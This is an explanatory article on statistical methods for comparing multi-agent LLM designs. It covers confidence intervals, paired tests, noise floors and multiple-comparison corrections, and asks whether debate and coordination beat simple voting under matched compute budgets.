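The usual 95% interval for a success rate, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with few results. For 18 successes in 20 runs, it goes from 77% to 103%. For 20 in 20, both this interval and a bootstrap interval have no width, as if the system could never fail.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods in simulations of small evaluations and built the best ones into a free program called *evalstats*. For a single success rate p̂ from n results, it uses the *Wilson interval*:

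[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that is compatible with the observed one, using the standard error that each true rate would produce. It gives 70% to 97% for 18 successes in 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 in 20.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because they were too narrow in nearly all the simulations. One smoothed version was wide enough for partial-credit scores and ratings, but became too wide as the sample grew. For partial credit between 0 and 1, *evalstats* instead stretches the scale so that both limits are infinitely far away, calculates a t-interval on that scale and converts it back. The program gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This cutoff is partly a judgement call, and a researcher with ten runs can still learn something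 from a wide interval.

These recommendations apply to one result per task. Entering five runs of 20 tasks as 100 separate results would repeat the pooling mistake. *evalstats* has a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves the evidence for it to later work. The simulations cover only scores with fixed limits, which excludes costs and profits.

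## How can two multi-agent designs be compared despite the noise?

The most reliable way to compare two designs is to run both several times on each task and analyse the differences task by task. This *paired comparison* prevents either design from scoring higher because it got easier tasks, but only repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck in individual runs.

In the earlier 100-task example, a system succeeded 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% of the time on the rest, and its score had a standard error of 4.9 percentage points with one run per task. If two such designs attempt different sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or 6.9 points. If they attempt the same tasks, and the same tasks are hard for both, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points with one run per task and 2.4 points with five. With different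 sets of tasks, five runs per task would only reduce it to 4.9 points.

For n tasks with k runs each, the general formula is

variance of the difference = [V + (W_A + W_B)/k] / n,

where W_A and W_B are the designs' within-task variances and V is the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between their success rates. The paired figures above assume that V is zero, which means that one design's advantage is the same on every task. Designs with different strengths break this assumption. If A succeeds 90% of the time exactly where B succeeds 30% of the time, and the reverse on the other half, V is 0.36. The standard error with one run each is then 8.1 points, which is worse than with separate sets of tasks.

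Pairing also requires both systems to receive exactly the same tasks. Jarmak rejected one of her own planned pairings because one system would have received a modified copy of the software project and the other the original. Missing results cause a similar problem. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), graders accepted 21.4% of the reports by Google's agent and 9.5% of those by each of two rivals. But on the 70 prompts with grades for all three agents, no agent had a detectable lead over another. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) similarly concludes that close ranks on public leaderboards often aren't enough to identify a winner once the analysis uses shared tasks and includes the uncertainty.

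### The sign test and McNemar's test

When each design attempts each task once, tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to separate them. The *sign test* uses only the *discordant* tasks, on which exactly one design succeeds. If the designs are equally good, each discordant task is like a coin toss. With d discordant tasks, of which the leading design wins w, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(d, w) + C(d, w + 1) + … + C(d, d)] / 2ᵈ.

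In *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of 110 programming tasks in a game engine, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Claude Fable 5 did not. If each of these 29 tasks were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 2.4% of the time. Even if one design wins every task on which two designs differ, there must be at least six such tasks for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

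For success-or-failure scores, the exact form of *McNemar's test* is the same calculation. A common approximation, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses, compares

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

with a standard table, where a and b are the two designs' wins. For 21 and 8 it gives 4.97 and a p-value of 0.026, close to the exact result.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. The p-value does account for ordinary one-off failures, because they are equally likely to affect either of two equally good designs, but not for anything that affects a whole run, such as a slow server on the day the researchers tested design B. Jarmak cites an extreme case from 2018, in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from identical machine-learning methods and found "significant"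 differences in up to 26% of comparisons. Those methods trained a new network each time, so one lucky start could raise the score on every test item, a problem that agents sharing a trained model avoid.

Comparisons with several runs per task need a different analysis. *DRBENCHER* (2026) takes the majority result of three runs on each question and applies McNemar's test. This is simple, but it changes the quantity being estimated. A design that succeeds in 60% of its runs has a successful majority 65% of the time, and one that succeeds in 40% has one only 35% of the time, so a 20-point difference becomes 30 points. Averaging the runs within each task and testing the differences between those averages keeps the original scale.

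### Three protocols that should have tied

The clearest measurement of noise between multi-agent designs comes from an experiment in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) that was designed to test whether agents do better when they can learn from each other's failures. The experiment used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and software checks the resulting database. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer, at temperature 0.

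Agents attempted 100 tasks twice under each of three protocols. After a failed attempt, the software stored the agent's last three tool calls. In the *pull* protocol, the next agent received a summary of the stored failures at the start. In the *intercept* protocol, the next agent received a warning whenever it repeated a stored call. The third protocol had no coordination and did not use the stored calls.

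On the second attempt, all three protocols succeeded on 54% of tasks. Their results differed on the first attempt, even though the store was still empty and coordination could not have had any effect. Pull succeeded on 62% of tasks, no coordination on 54% and intercept on 44%. The 18-point gap between pull and intercept was significant (p = 0.012), even after a correction for the three comparisons.

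Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then repeated the experiment on the same tasks, which they call a second seed:

| Gap on the first attempt (wins to losses) | First seed | Second seed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination minus intercept | +10 pp (21 to 11) | 0 pp (13 to 13) | +5 pp |
| Pull minus no coordination | +8 pp (18 to 10) | −3 pp (15 to 18) | +2.5 pp |
| Pull minus intercept | +18 pp (27 to 9) | −3 pp (18 to 21) | +7.5 pp |

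The 18-point lead became a 3-point deficit. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had suspected that the pull software slightly changed the agent's behaviour even with an empty store, but they withdrew that explanation after the second seed.

They consider only the first row a clean comparison, because the pull software still processes the empty store at every turn. On a separate sample of ten tasks, they checked that all three protocols sent identical first requests to the model. Over both seeds, the difference in the clean comparison was +5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. This is their estimate of the *noise floor*, the difference that can appear between two setups that match in every respect that should matter.

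The coin-toss model predicts most of this noise. With d discordant tasks out of n, the standard error of the gap between two equivalent designs is about √d/n. For 32 discordant tasks out of 100, it is 5.7 points, so about 95% of such gaps should lie within 11 points of zero. Gaps of 10 and 0 fall within that range, but a gap of 18 is much rarer. We can't tell from the second seed whether that gap arose by chance or because something affected one protocol's whole first batch.

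The experiment provides little evidence about whether coordination works. The protocols had something to share only when a first attempt failed, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also compared second attempts on tasks that both protocols had failed the first time. On 35 such tasks, intercept succeeded 20% of the time and no coordination 34%, but their results differed on only 17 tasks, of which intercept solved 6 and no coordination 11 (p = 0.33). Pull and intercept tied on the 29 tasks that both had initially failed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy interpret these results as no detectable effect, which is different from evidence of no effect.

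### How many tasks would settle it?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of Δ at the usual 5% threshold, a paired comparison with one run each needs roughly

n = 7.85 × D/Δ²

tasks, where D is the share of tasks that are discordant. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's more exact calculation uses the 32% discordance from their first seed and assumes that the weaker design succeeds half the time:

| True gain | Tasks for each design, separate sets | Tasks, same set |
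|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 pp | 388 | 249 |
| 15 pp | 170 | 110 |
| 20 pp | 93 | 61 |

The public retail benchmark has 114 tasks, so a single paired run can reliably detect a gain of about 15 points but not 10. Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also compared their noise floor with ten published gains from eight papers on multi-agent coordination. Seven of the gains are below 12 points, the top of the clean interval. These include gains of about 6 points for the AutoGen framework on mathematics problems and 11 for Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on its failures, on a set of programming problems. One gain, 13.5 points, is above 12 but below 15, the top of the interval for pull and intercept. The other two, 17.5 and 22 points, are above both limits.

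They warn that the comparison doesn't refute those papers. The floor applies only to one model and one set of tasks. The published gains come from other models, tasks and measures, and any of them may be real in its own setting. One gain is in a text-similarity score and another is in a quality rating, neither of which is on the same scale as a success rate.

Another reason for caution is that the 12-point figure depends on the size of the experiment. It is the upper end of an interval from 200 paired attempts, and more attempts would bring it closer to the true difference, which should be zero for equivalent protocols. At the same rate of disagreement, a 6-point gain on 1,000 tasks would be more than three standard errors from zero. A published gain is therefore best compared with the noise in its own experiment.

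Small samples limit some of the study's other conclusions too. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy reran each protocol against itself on 30 tasks, found gaps of 0 to 3.3 points, and concluded that randomness in the model service contributes at most 3 points. But if repeats disagree on 30% of tasks, the standard error with 30 tasks is 10 points, so the small gaps they found don't rule out much larger ones. They also argue that the floor varies, based on trials with airline customers and with a larger model, but those trials used only 30 tasks each.

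### The diagnosis system as a second noise floor

*CausalOdyssey*, the system for diagnosing rare diseases, provides a second noise floor with more cases and less disagreement. The table shows how its accuracy on 624 patients changed when the developer removed each of three agents that could not affect the ranking. The diagnosing agent ranked either 10 or 30 candidate diseases:

| Agent removed | Change with 10 candidates | Change with 30 candidates |
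|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −1.28 pp | −1.76 pp |
| Narrator | +2.40 pp | +0.80 pp |
| Interrogator | +0.80 pp | +0.16 pp |

None of the six changes was significant under McNemar's test, though the largest came close (p = 0.063). In the comparison that removed the verifier with 30 candidates, 57 of the 624 patients changed outcome. The standard error is √57/624, or 1.2 points, so equivalent systems should usually differ by less than 2.4 points. This threshold is much lower than the one in the retail experiment because there were six times as many cases and only 9% of them changed outcome.

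A significant difference can also be attributed to the wrong cause. With 10 candidates, the four-agent system beat an earlier single-agent version by 4.4 points (89 patients to 40, p = 0.00002), but the three added agents can't change the ranking. The paper instead attributes the gain to the diagnosing agent's prompt, which the developer had revised between the two runs. It recommends publishing the spread between reruns of the unchanged system beside any such test, and checking that the removed agent can affect the score.

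Jarmak reports a smaller case from her own evaluation tool. One configuration led another by 0.054 on five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on one of them. After three runs each, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero, and the advantage on that task disappeared.

### Three runs on 24 problems

Repeating runs doesn't help much when the benchmark is tiny. In *MAS-ZERO*, Ke, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one agent designs a new team of agents for every problem. They tested it on 24 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where each problem is worth 4.2 points, and on GPQA, a larger set of graduate-level science questions. They ran each system three times.

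With GPT-4o, the standard deviation between runs on AIME was 5.9 points for MAS-ZERO and 7.1 for a debate between agents. On GPQA, MAS-ZERO's standard deviation was only 0.5 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. Yet the two benchmarks have equal weight in the headline gain of 16.7 points over a method in which a model revises its own answers. About 14.6 of those points come from AIME, where MAS-ZERO solved eight problems and the other method solved one.

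The lead over AFlow, the strongest rival system on average, is less certain. MAS-ZERO solved eight AIME problems and AFlow solved five. In a single run with those scores, the best possible paired result for MAS-ZERO would be three wins and no losses, and a sign test would give p = 0.25.

The three repeats allow another check. *Welch's test* is a t-test that lets the two designs have different spreads. It divides the difference in means by

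√(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where s is the standard deviation between runs and n the number of runs. Most of the published standard deviations fit whole numbers of problems only if the calculation divided by three instead of two, which makes them about 18% too small for this purpose. After correcting for that, Welch's test gives p of about 0.08. Ke and colleagues call MAS-ZERO "significantly stronger" than nearly all its rivals, but they report no test, and for AFlow on AIME the evidence falls short of the usual threshold.

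The main results may not be averages of the three runs. If the standard deviations are read the same way, the debate system must have solved at least 1.7 problems per run on average, but the main table lists only one.

### Five runs on 19 projects and 104 tasks

In *CodeTeam*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stronger method to evaluate a system that writes whole software projects from a description. Several agents each propose a plan, another chooses one, developer agents write the files, and a testing agent sends faulty files back for repair. The researchers compared CodeTeam with six other workflows using the same model, with five runs of each task. They averaged the five runs before applying a paired t-test, so the 19 projects counted as 19 observations, not 95.

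On those 19 projects, the score measured how closely the structure of the generated code matched a reference. CodeTeam beat an earlier system called CodeS by 3.84 points, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 5.59. The two systems did well or badly on many of the same projects, so their published project scores had a correlation of 0.76. Treating the scores as two separate samples gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.05. Pairing the scores by project halves the standard error to 0.93 and lowers the p-value to about 0.0007.

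A second benchmark of 104 tasks ran the generated code through real tests. On average, CodeTeam passed 48.2% of the tests and CodeS passed 43.3%. CodeTeam did better on 67 tasks and worse on 36, so its lead didn't come from a few exceptional tasks. But it also used about four times as much computing time, which may explain some of the gain, so the result doesn't show how much coordination helped.

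The closest competing design, a coordinator that hands tasks to worker agents, scored 1.67 points below CodeTeam, with an interval from −1.03 to 4.35 for the difference. CodeTeam could therefore be slightly worse or more than 4 points better. Even 520 runs of each design weren't enough to show which of these two well-organised teams, built on the same model, was better.

### Trying many designs

The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. With 13 independent tests of equally good designs, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%.

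The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. *Holm's method* gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1 and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. *GameEngineBench* compares 11 configurations in 55 pairs, and Holm's method raises the p-value for Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.5 from 0.024 to 0.482. The benchmark therefore reports a tie, although Claude solved 13 more tasks. A researcher who had planned only that one comparison could have used the original p-value.

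With three or more designs, *Cochran's Q test* first checks whether any of the success rates differ. *Terminal Agents* (2026) uses it for three coding agents, then applies McNemar's test to each pair with Holm's correction. A 17-to-3 split on one set of tasks was significant after correction, but a 16-to-7 split on another was not.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 changes to CodeTeam, such as removing the testing agent or fixing the number of developers. Seven of the changes had 95% intervals that excluded zero, but only four remained significant after Holm's correction. One that did not was planning with a single agent, which lowered the score by 1.58 points (interval 0.45 to 2.70, corrected p = 0.138). This result suggests that having several planners helps, but does not establish it.

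All 13 changes are also compared with the same set of reference runs. If those runs happened to go well, every change would look harmful, and 12 of the 13 did lower the score. Repeating the reference runs would show how much of this pattern is due to luck. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* repeats only the main version, comparing one run of each variant with three runs of it.

Correction is no substitute for repetition. The 18-point gap between pull and intercept survived a Bonferroni correction and still disappeared on the second seed.

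Choosing the highest-scoring of many designs creates a related problem, the *winner's curse*. Suppose ten designs are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3.9 points, as with one run on the fixed 100 tasks. On average, the highest score will be about 6 points above that design's true rate. Five runs per task reduce the excess to about 2.7 points.

Automatic search makes this worse because it selects repeatedly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep the ones that score well. After 19 rounds, the gain on the items used for selection exceeded the gain on 300 new items by 10.8 points when the selection set had 16 items, by 6.1 with 64 and by 1.8 with 256. A statistical adjustment removed most of the average error without extra tests. With 16 items, however, it still left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual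 settings, so testing the chosen design on new tasks is safer.

### Designs that differ in spread

Two designs can have similar averages but very different risks. On the 104 coding tasks, CodeTeam's scores had a standard deviation of 18.2 points, compared with 13.3 for its closest rival. CodeTeam passed at least 90% of the tests in 16 of its 520 attempts, and no other workflow did. A wider spread may also mean more very poor attempts. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, CodeTeam would score below 20% in about 6% of attempts and the rival in about 2%. The standard deviations combine differences between tasks with differences between runs, so they don't show which design is less consistent on a given task.

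To compare how much two designs vary between runs, a researcher can calculate each design's standard deviation over the repeated runs of every task, then compare those figures task by task, as with the averages. Five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation for any one task, but the average over 100 tasks can be quite precise.

A paired t-test uses only the differences between paired scores, so unequal spread isn't a problem. The sign test needs more care with open-ended scores because, like the Mann–Whitney test, it ignores the size of each win and loss.

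### A protocol for comparing two designs

1. Choose the estimand and the smallest difference that would change the decision, and write both down before the main runs. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of agents' memory, set such a rule in advance. A method had to reduce harmful outcomes by at least 10 points, with p below 0.05, and lower accuracy by no more than 3 points.

2. Give both designs the same tasks, model version, tools, limits and grader, and match or report their computing budgets. Alternate their runs, so that a slow server or a model update affects both.

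3. Run a pilot with two or three runs per task. The number of tasks needed is about 7.85 × s²/Δ², where s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences at the planned number of runs and Δ is the smallest difference that matters.

4. Compare the simpler design with itself by treating two sets of its runs as if they came from different designs. If the gap is as large as Δ, add tasks or runs before testing anything else.

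5. Run both designs in full and keep every result, apart from infrastructure faults that meet a rule set in advance.

6. Average the runs within each task and subtract one design's average from the other's. Report the mean difference with a 95% interval and the number of tasks that each design won. Use a paired t-test for averages over several runs, and McNemar's test for a single success-or-failure run.

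7. Compare the designs' failure rates and their spread within tasks, especially if the score is a cost or a profit.

8. Correct the p-values for every comparison in the experiment, including those left out of the final report. If the winner came from a search over many designs, test it again against the baseline on new tasks.

9. Declare a winner only if the interval excludes zero and the difference is large enough to matter. If the interval includes both zero and Δ, report that the experiment couldn't decide.

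## Do multi-agent systems gain only by averaging out random errors?

When all the agents see the same information, most of what a multi-agent system gains over a single run seems to come from averaging out random errors. When agents can divide the work, some gains clearly come from something else, but few researchers have compared those systems with a single agent given the same budget.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of its runs and makes a one-off error in the rest. If five agents use that model and err independently, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. The five-agent system beats a single run by about 9 percentage points, even if the agents never exchange a message. A researcher could get the same gain by running one agent five times and taking the most common answer.

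### The arithmetic of a vote

If K agents (an odd number) are each right with probability p and err independently, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(K−j), for j from (K + 1)/2 to K.

For five agents with p = 0.7, the chances of three, four and five correct answers are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With p = 0.4, it is right only 32% of the time. Both figures assume that all the wrong answers agree. If they all differ, two correct votes are enough to win:

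| One agent is right | Vote of five, wrong answers agree | Vote of five, wrong answers all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 81% |
| 40% | 32% | 66% |
| 30% | 16% | 47% |

Voting can therefore raise or lower a benchmark score. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, a system succeeded 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. Voting across five runs would lower that average to 58% if the wrong answers agree and raise it to 74% if they all differ.

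*Self-consistency* is a vote over repeated samples from one model. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points without extra training. Voting works well for arithmetic because each problem has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones.

### When agents share a mistake

Voting helps less when agents fail on the same questions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that, by the formula given earlier for correlated judges, eight attempts with an error correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent votes. Even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. The paper tests whether giving each voter a different strategy, such as working backwards, can lower the correlation, and concludes that this doesn't work.

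For repeated runs of one model, this correlation is the intraclass correlation from the section on repeated runs. It is high when some questions are hard for the model every time, and voting can't fix its errors on those questions. Voting also can't correct a bad rule that every sample follows, which may be why it failed to steady the orders in the Beer Game.

Different models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

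Repeated runs of one model can share mistakes too. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found the same misreadings in two or more of three runs of a Gemini model on questions about videos. A vote over the three runs scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a single run, although a gap this small could be chance.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agree. The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. Turning reasoning on made wrong answers agree more often in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's rate of agreement rose from 30% to 49%.

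Reasoning also made wrong answers less common. The share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on those mathematics problems with or without reasoning.

### A vote as a safety system

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, analyse a vote of three agents the way engineers analyse a machine with backup parts. They calculate the failure rate as

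v + (1 − v)Φ,

where v is the chance that the voting step itself fails and Φ is the chance that at least two agents fail. A further number, γ, is the share of the strongest agent's failures that come from a cause affecting all three agents at once.

Suppose three agents decide by majority vote, each agent fails 10% of the time, and the voting step never fails. If the agents err independently, the system fails 2.8% of the time. If half of each agent's failures have a shared cause (γ = 0.5), the system fails 5.8% of the time, and adding more agents could never bring that below 5%. If every failure is shared, the system is no better than one agent. If the agents err independently but the voting step fails 5% of the time, the system fails 7.7% of the time.

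Tunctürk and colleagues tested this on software that reads a web page from the European Chemicals Agency and lists a substance's hazard statements. Three models read the pages for nine substances ten times each. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, they got these results:

| System | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
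| Vote of the three | 1 of 70 |

The vote did much better than the average model, which failed about 18% of the time, but no better than GPT-5 mini alone. The vote failed once, after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, but one of them had left out a hazard statement.

Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the calculated upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The increase was small because the framework counts shared failures only among the strongest agent's failures, and GPT-5 mini hardly ever failed, so the result doesn't show that shared mistakes are harmless. A mistake shared only by the two weaker models would also outvote the strongest one, but γ doesn't include it. If the weaker models failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs. They never failed together, but this is weak evidence about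 correlation because Gemini failed on only one substance and Qwen on three.

### The vote before the debate

In a typical debate between agents, each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. Researchers can therefore count the first-round answers as a vote taken before any discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) did this in *Debate or Vote* with five copies of each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on seven sets of questions.

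Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averages the 14 combinations of model and question set:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.670 |
| Vote of five | 0.747 |
| Debate among five, two rounds | 0.715 |

On average, debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single run but about 3 points lower than the vote. About half of that deficit comes from one combination, Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. Across all 14 combinations, debate beat the vote in six, tied in one and lost in seven, and the median difference was less than one point. These results better support the claim that debate adds little to a vote than the claim that it does harm. However, longer debates did worse, averaging about 69% after five rounds.

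Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks answers in proportion to the weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for each time it saw that answer. Suppose the weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the agent is right 60% of the time. If it then sees five answers that are each right 60% of the time, it will on average add 3 to the first weight and 2 to the second, so its expected chance of being right stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value stays the same a *martingale*.

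The agents in this model count answers but never judge the arguments for them. Real agents can sometimes do better. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, discussion corrected far more groups than it misled, except on ethics questions.

### Matching the computing budget

A fair comparison has to take cost into account, because five agents that talk for several rounds use many more tokens than a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts comparisons into four categories by the single-agent baseline they use:

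| Category | Baseline |
|---|---|
| A | One greedy pass, in which the model picks the most likely token at every step |
| B | Several independent samples combined, for example by a vote, with no check that costs match |
| C | A single agent with the same limit on some resource, such as reasoning tokens or number of steps |
| D | Single-agent accuracy at a range of budgets, read off at the multi-agent system's cost |

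The researcher first declares which resources to match. A multi-agent system is then credited with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of each one. A baseline that used no more of any resource and did at least as well rules out a gain. Otherwise the result is undetermined. The vote in Choi and colleagues' experiment was part of the debate's first round, so it used fewer resources than the full debate. It rules out a gain in the eight combinations where debate lost or tied. The six that debate won are undetermined, because a vote over more samples, using the same resources as the debate, might have done equally well.

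To find how many samples match a debate, suppose K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest answers. If an answer makes up a share r of the tokens in one sample, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. Five agents debating for three rounds make only 15 calls, but with r = 0.185 they use as many tokens as 22 samples. A vote of five is therefore a much cheaper baseline than it appears.

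This method works for answers that software can count, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. Two reports or computer programs are almost never identical, so they can't produce a majority. For those, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends adding one more call to choose among the independent drafts or combine them.

### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. In 356 of them, a baseline that used no more resources matched or beat the multi-agent system. Another 51 counted as gains for the multi-agent system, and the remaining 109 were undetermined.

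The studies reported both a greedy pass and a sampled baseline for 318 comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy pass in 123 of these, but in 53 of the 123 its advantage disappeared or reversed against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 gains over the greedy pass were larger than chance would readily explain, so many were probably noise. The noise-floor study by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suggests the same about small published gains.

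Against all sampled or budget-matched baselines, multi-agent systems scored on average 4.2 points (0.042) lower than the single agent. The gap was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and only 1.2 against budget-matched ones. The average multi-agent system also scored 3.2 points below a greedy pass, so stronger baselines can't explain the whole gap, and some of these designs were poor.

The nine studies aren't a representative sample. Six were designed to test multi-agent claims sceptically, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that study, the average deficit falls from 4.2 points to 2.9. In most of the tasks, every agent had the same information. Category D contains a single study with only two configurations, and its result was +2.0 points. That study used published curves to compare systems at similar costs, but didn't match the cost of each question.

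Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested this directly with Llama 3.1-8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7%, while the vote with 16 samples scored 58.1% and used about 29% fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of the debate, so the test can't rule out a small benefit from debate.

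After the debate, all five agents settled on the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. When the researcher replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions, accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%, so the content of the messages seems to have made little difference.

### When each agent knows something different

If all the agents have the same prompt and no outside tools, a message from one agent can't give another new information about the answer. It may still help the other agent reason better, but the same tokens could be used for extra samples instead. When each agent has different information, a vote among separate agents can't combine what they know, and communication could help much more.

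Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five agents choose among four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. All five saw facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also had private facts that favoured the right one.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote of 30 calls, each with part of the facts | 1.0% |
| Debate among five agents, each with part of the facts | 18.2% |
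| The same debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% |
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |

The debate beat the vote by 17 points with almost the same amount of compute, which averaging can't explain. But it did worse than guessing, and the agents did better with irrelevant messages than with real ones. They shared all their private facts in only 6% of the debates. An agent that favoured the wrong candidate almost never changed its mind when the other four agreed with it, but it often did when the messages were irrelevant. Giving all the facts to one agent was by far the best design, and it used only about 3% as many tokens as the debate.

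This was an artificial task for a small model, but stronger models can also be poor at sharing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini, even though both models were told to maximise the group's revenue and sharing information carried no penalty. How agents are connected also matters. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) kept the model fixed and changed which agents could exchange messages. Success at coordinating large groups ranged from above 90% to below 30%.

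### Dividing the work

The best case for multi-agent systems comes from tasks with parts that several agents can do at once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations of nine models on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four designs:

- In the independent design, agents work separately and software joins their outputs without a vote.
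- In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it.
- In the decentralised design, agents debate with one another.
- The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

This table gives average success rates for three of the five systems:

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
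| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

On financial analysis, the independent design gained 20 points with no vote and no messages between agents, so neither averaging nor discussion can explain the gain. Several agents can search more company filings and news reports than one, and an answer that joins their outputs may also be more likely to include the right facts. The orchestrator added another 8 points.

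The Minecraft tasks had few parts to divide. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. The centralised system assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

Kim and colleagues didn't compare their systems with a vote over several single-agent runs, so the gain on financial tasks doesn't show how much coordination helps when token use is equal. They gave the single agent more steps to compensate for working alone and report that token budgets matched. But their own figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that the centralised design used about three times as many tokens as the single agent.

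The financial result is also missing from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit. The audit took only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on software repair and command-line tasks, so its average of −4.2 points excludes one of the strongest positive results in the field.

### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues' best-known figures are for *error amplification*: 17.2 for the independent design, 7.8 for the decentralised one, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralised one, with a single agent set at 1. These figures cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, because the single agent already failed more than half the time on these tasks.

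The figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the run logs. The ratio of failure rates is a separate measure, which the paper puts at about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's average success rates imply that the independent design failed 1.18 times as often as the single agent, while the other three designs failed about as often as the single agent (0.98 to 1.03 times).

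The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. The paper's classification of errors records no coordination failures for the independent design, because its agents never coordinate. Amplification had no significant effect on performance by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the systems (p = 0.66). The order of the designs supports the idea that checking limits errors, but the sizes of the figures are little help in predicting how often a system will fail.

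The classification gives more direct evidence that checking helps. Agents forgot or left out established information in 24.1% of cases in the independent design and 8.3% in the centralised one. But too much coordination can cause problems, as in the hybrid design, where agents misunderstood or conflicted with each other in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in the centralised design.

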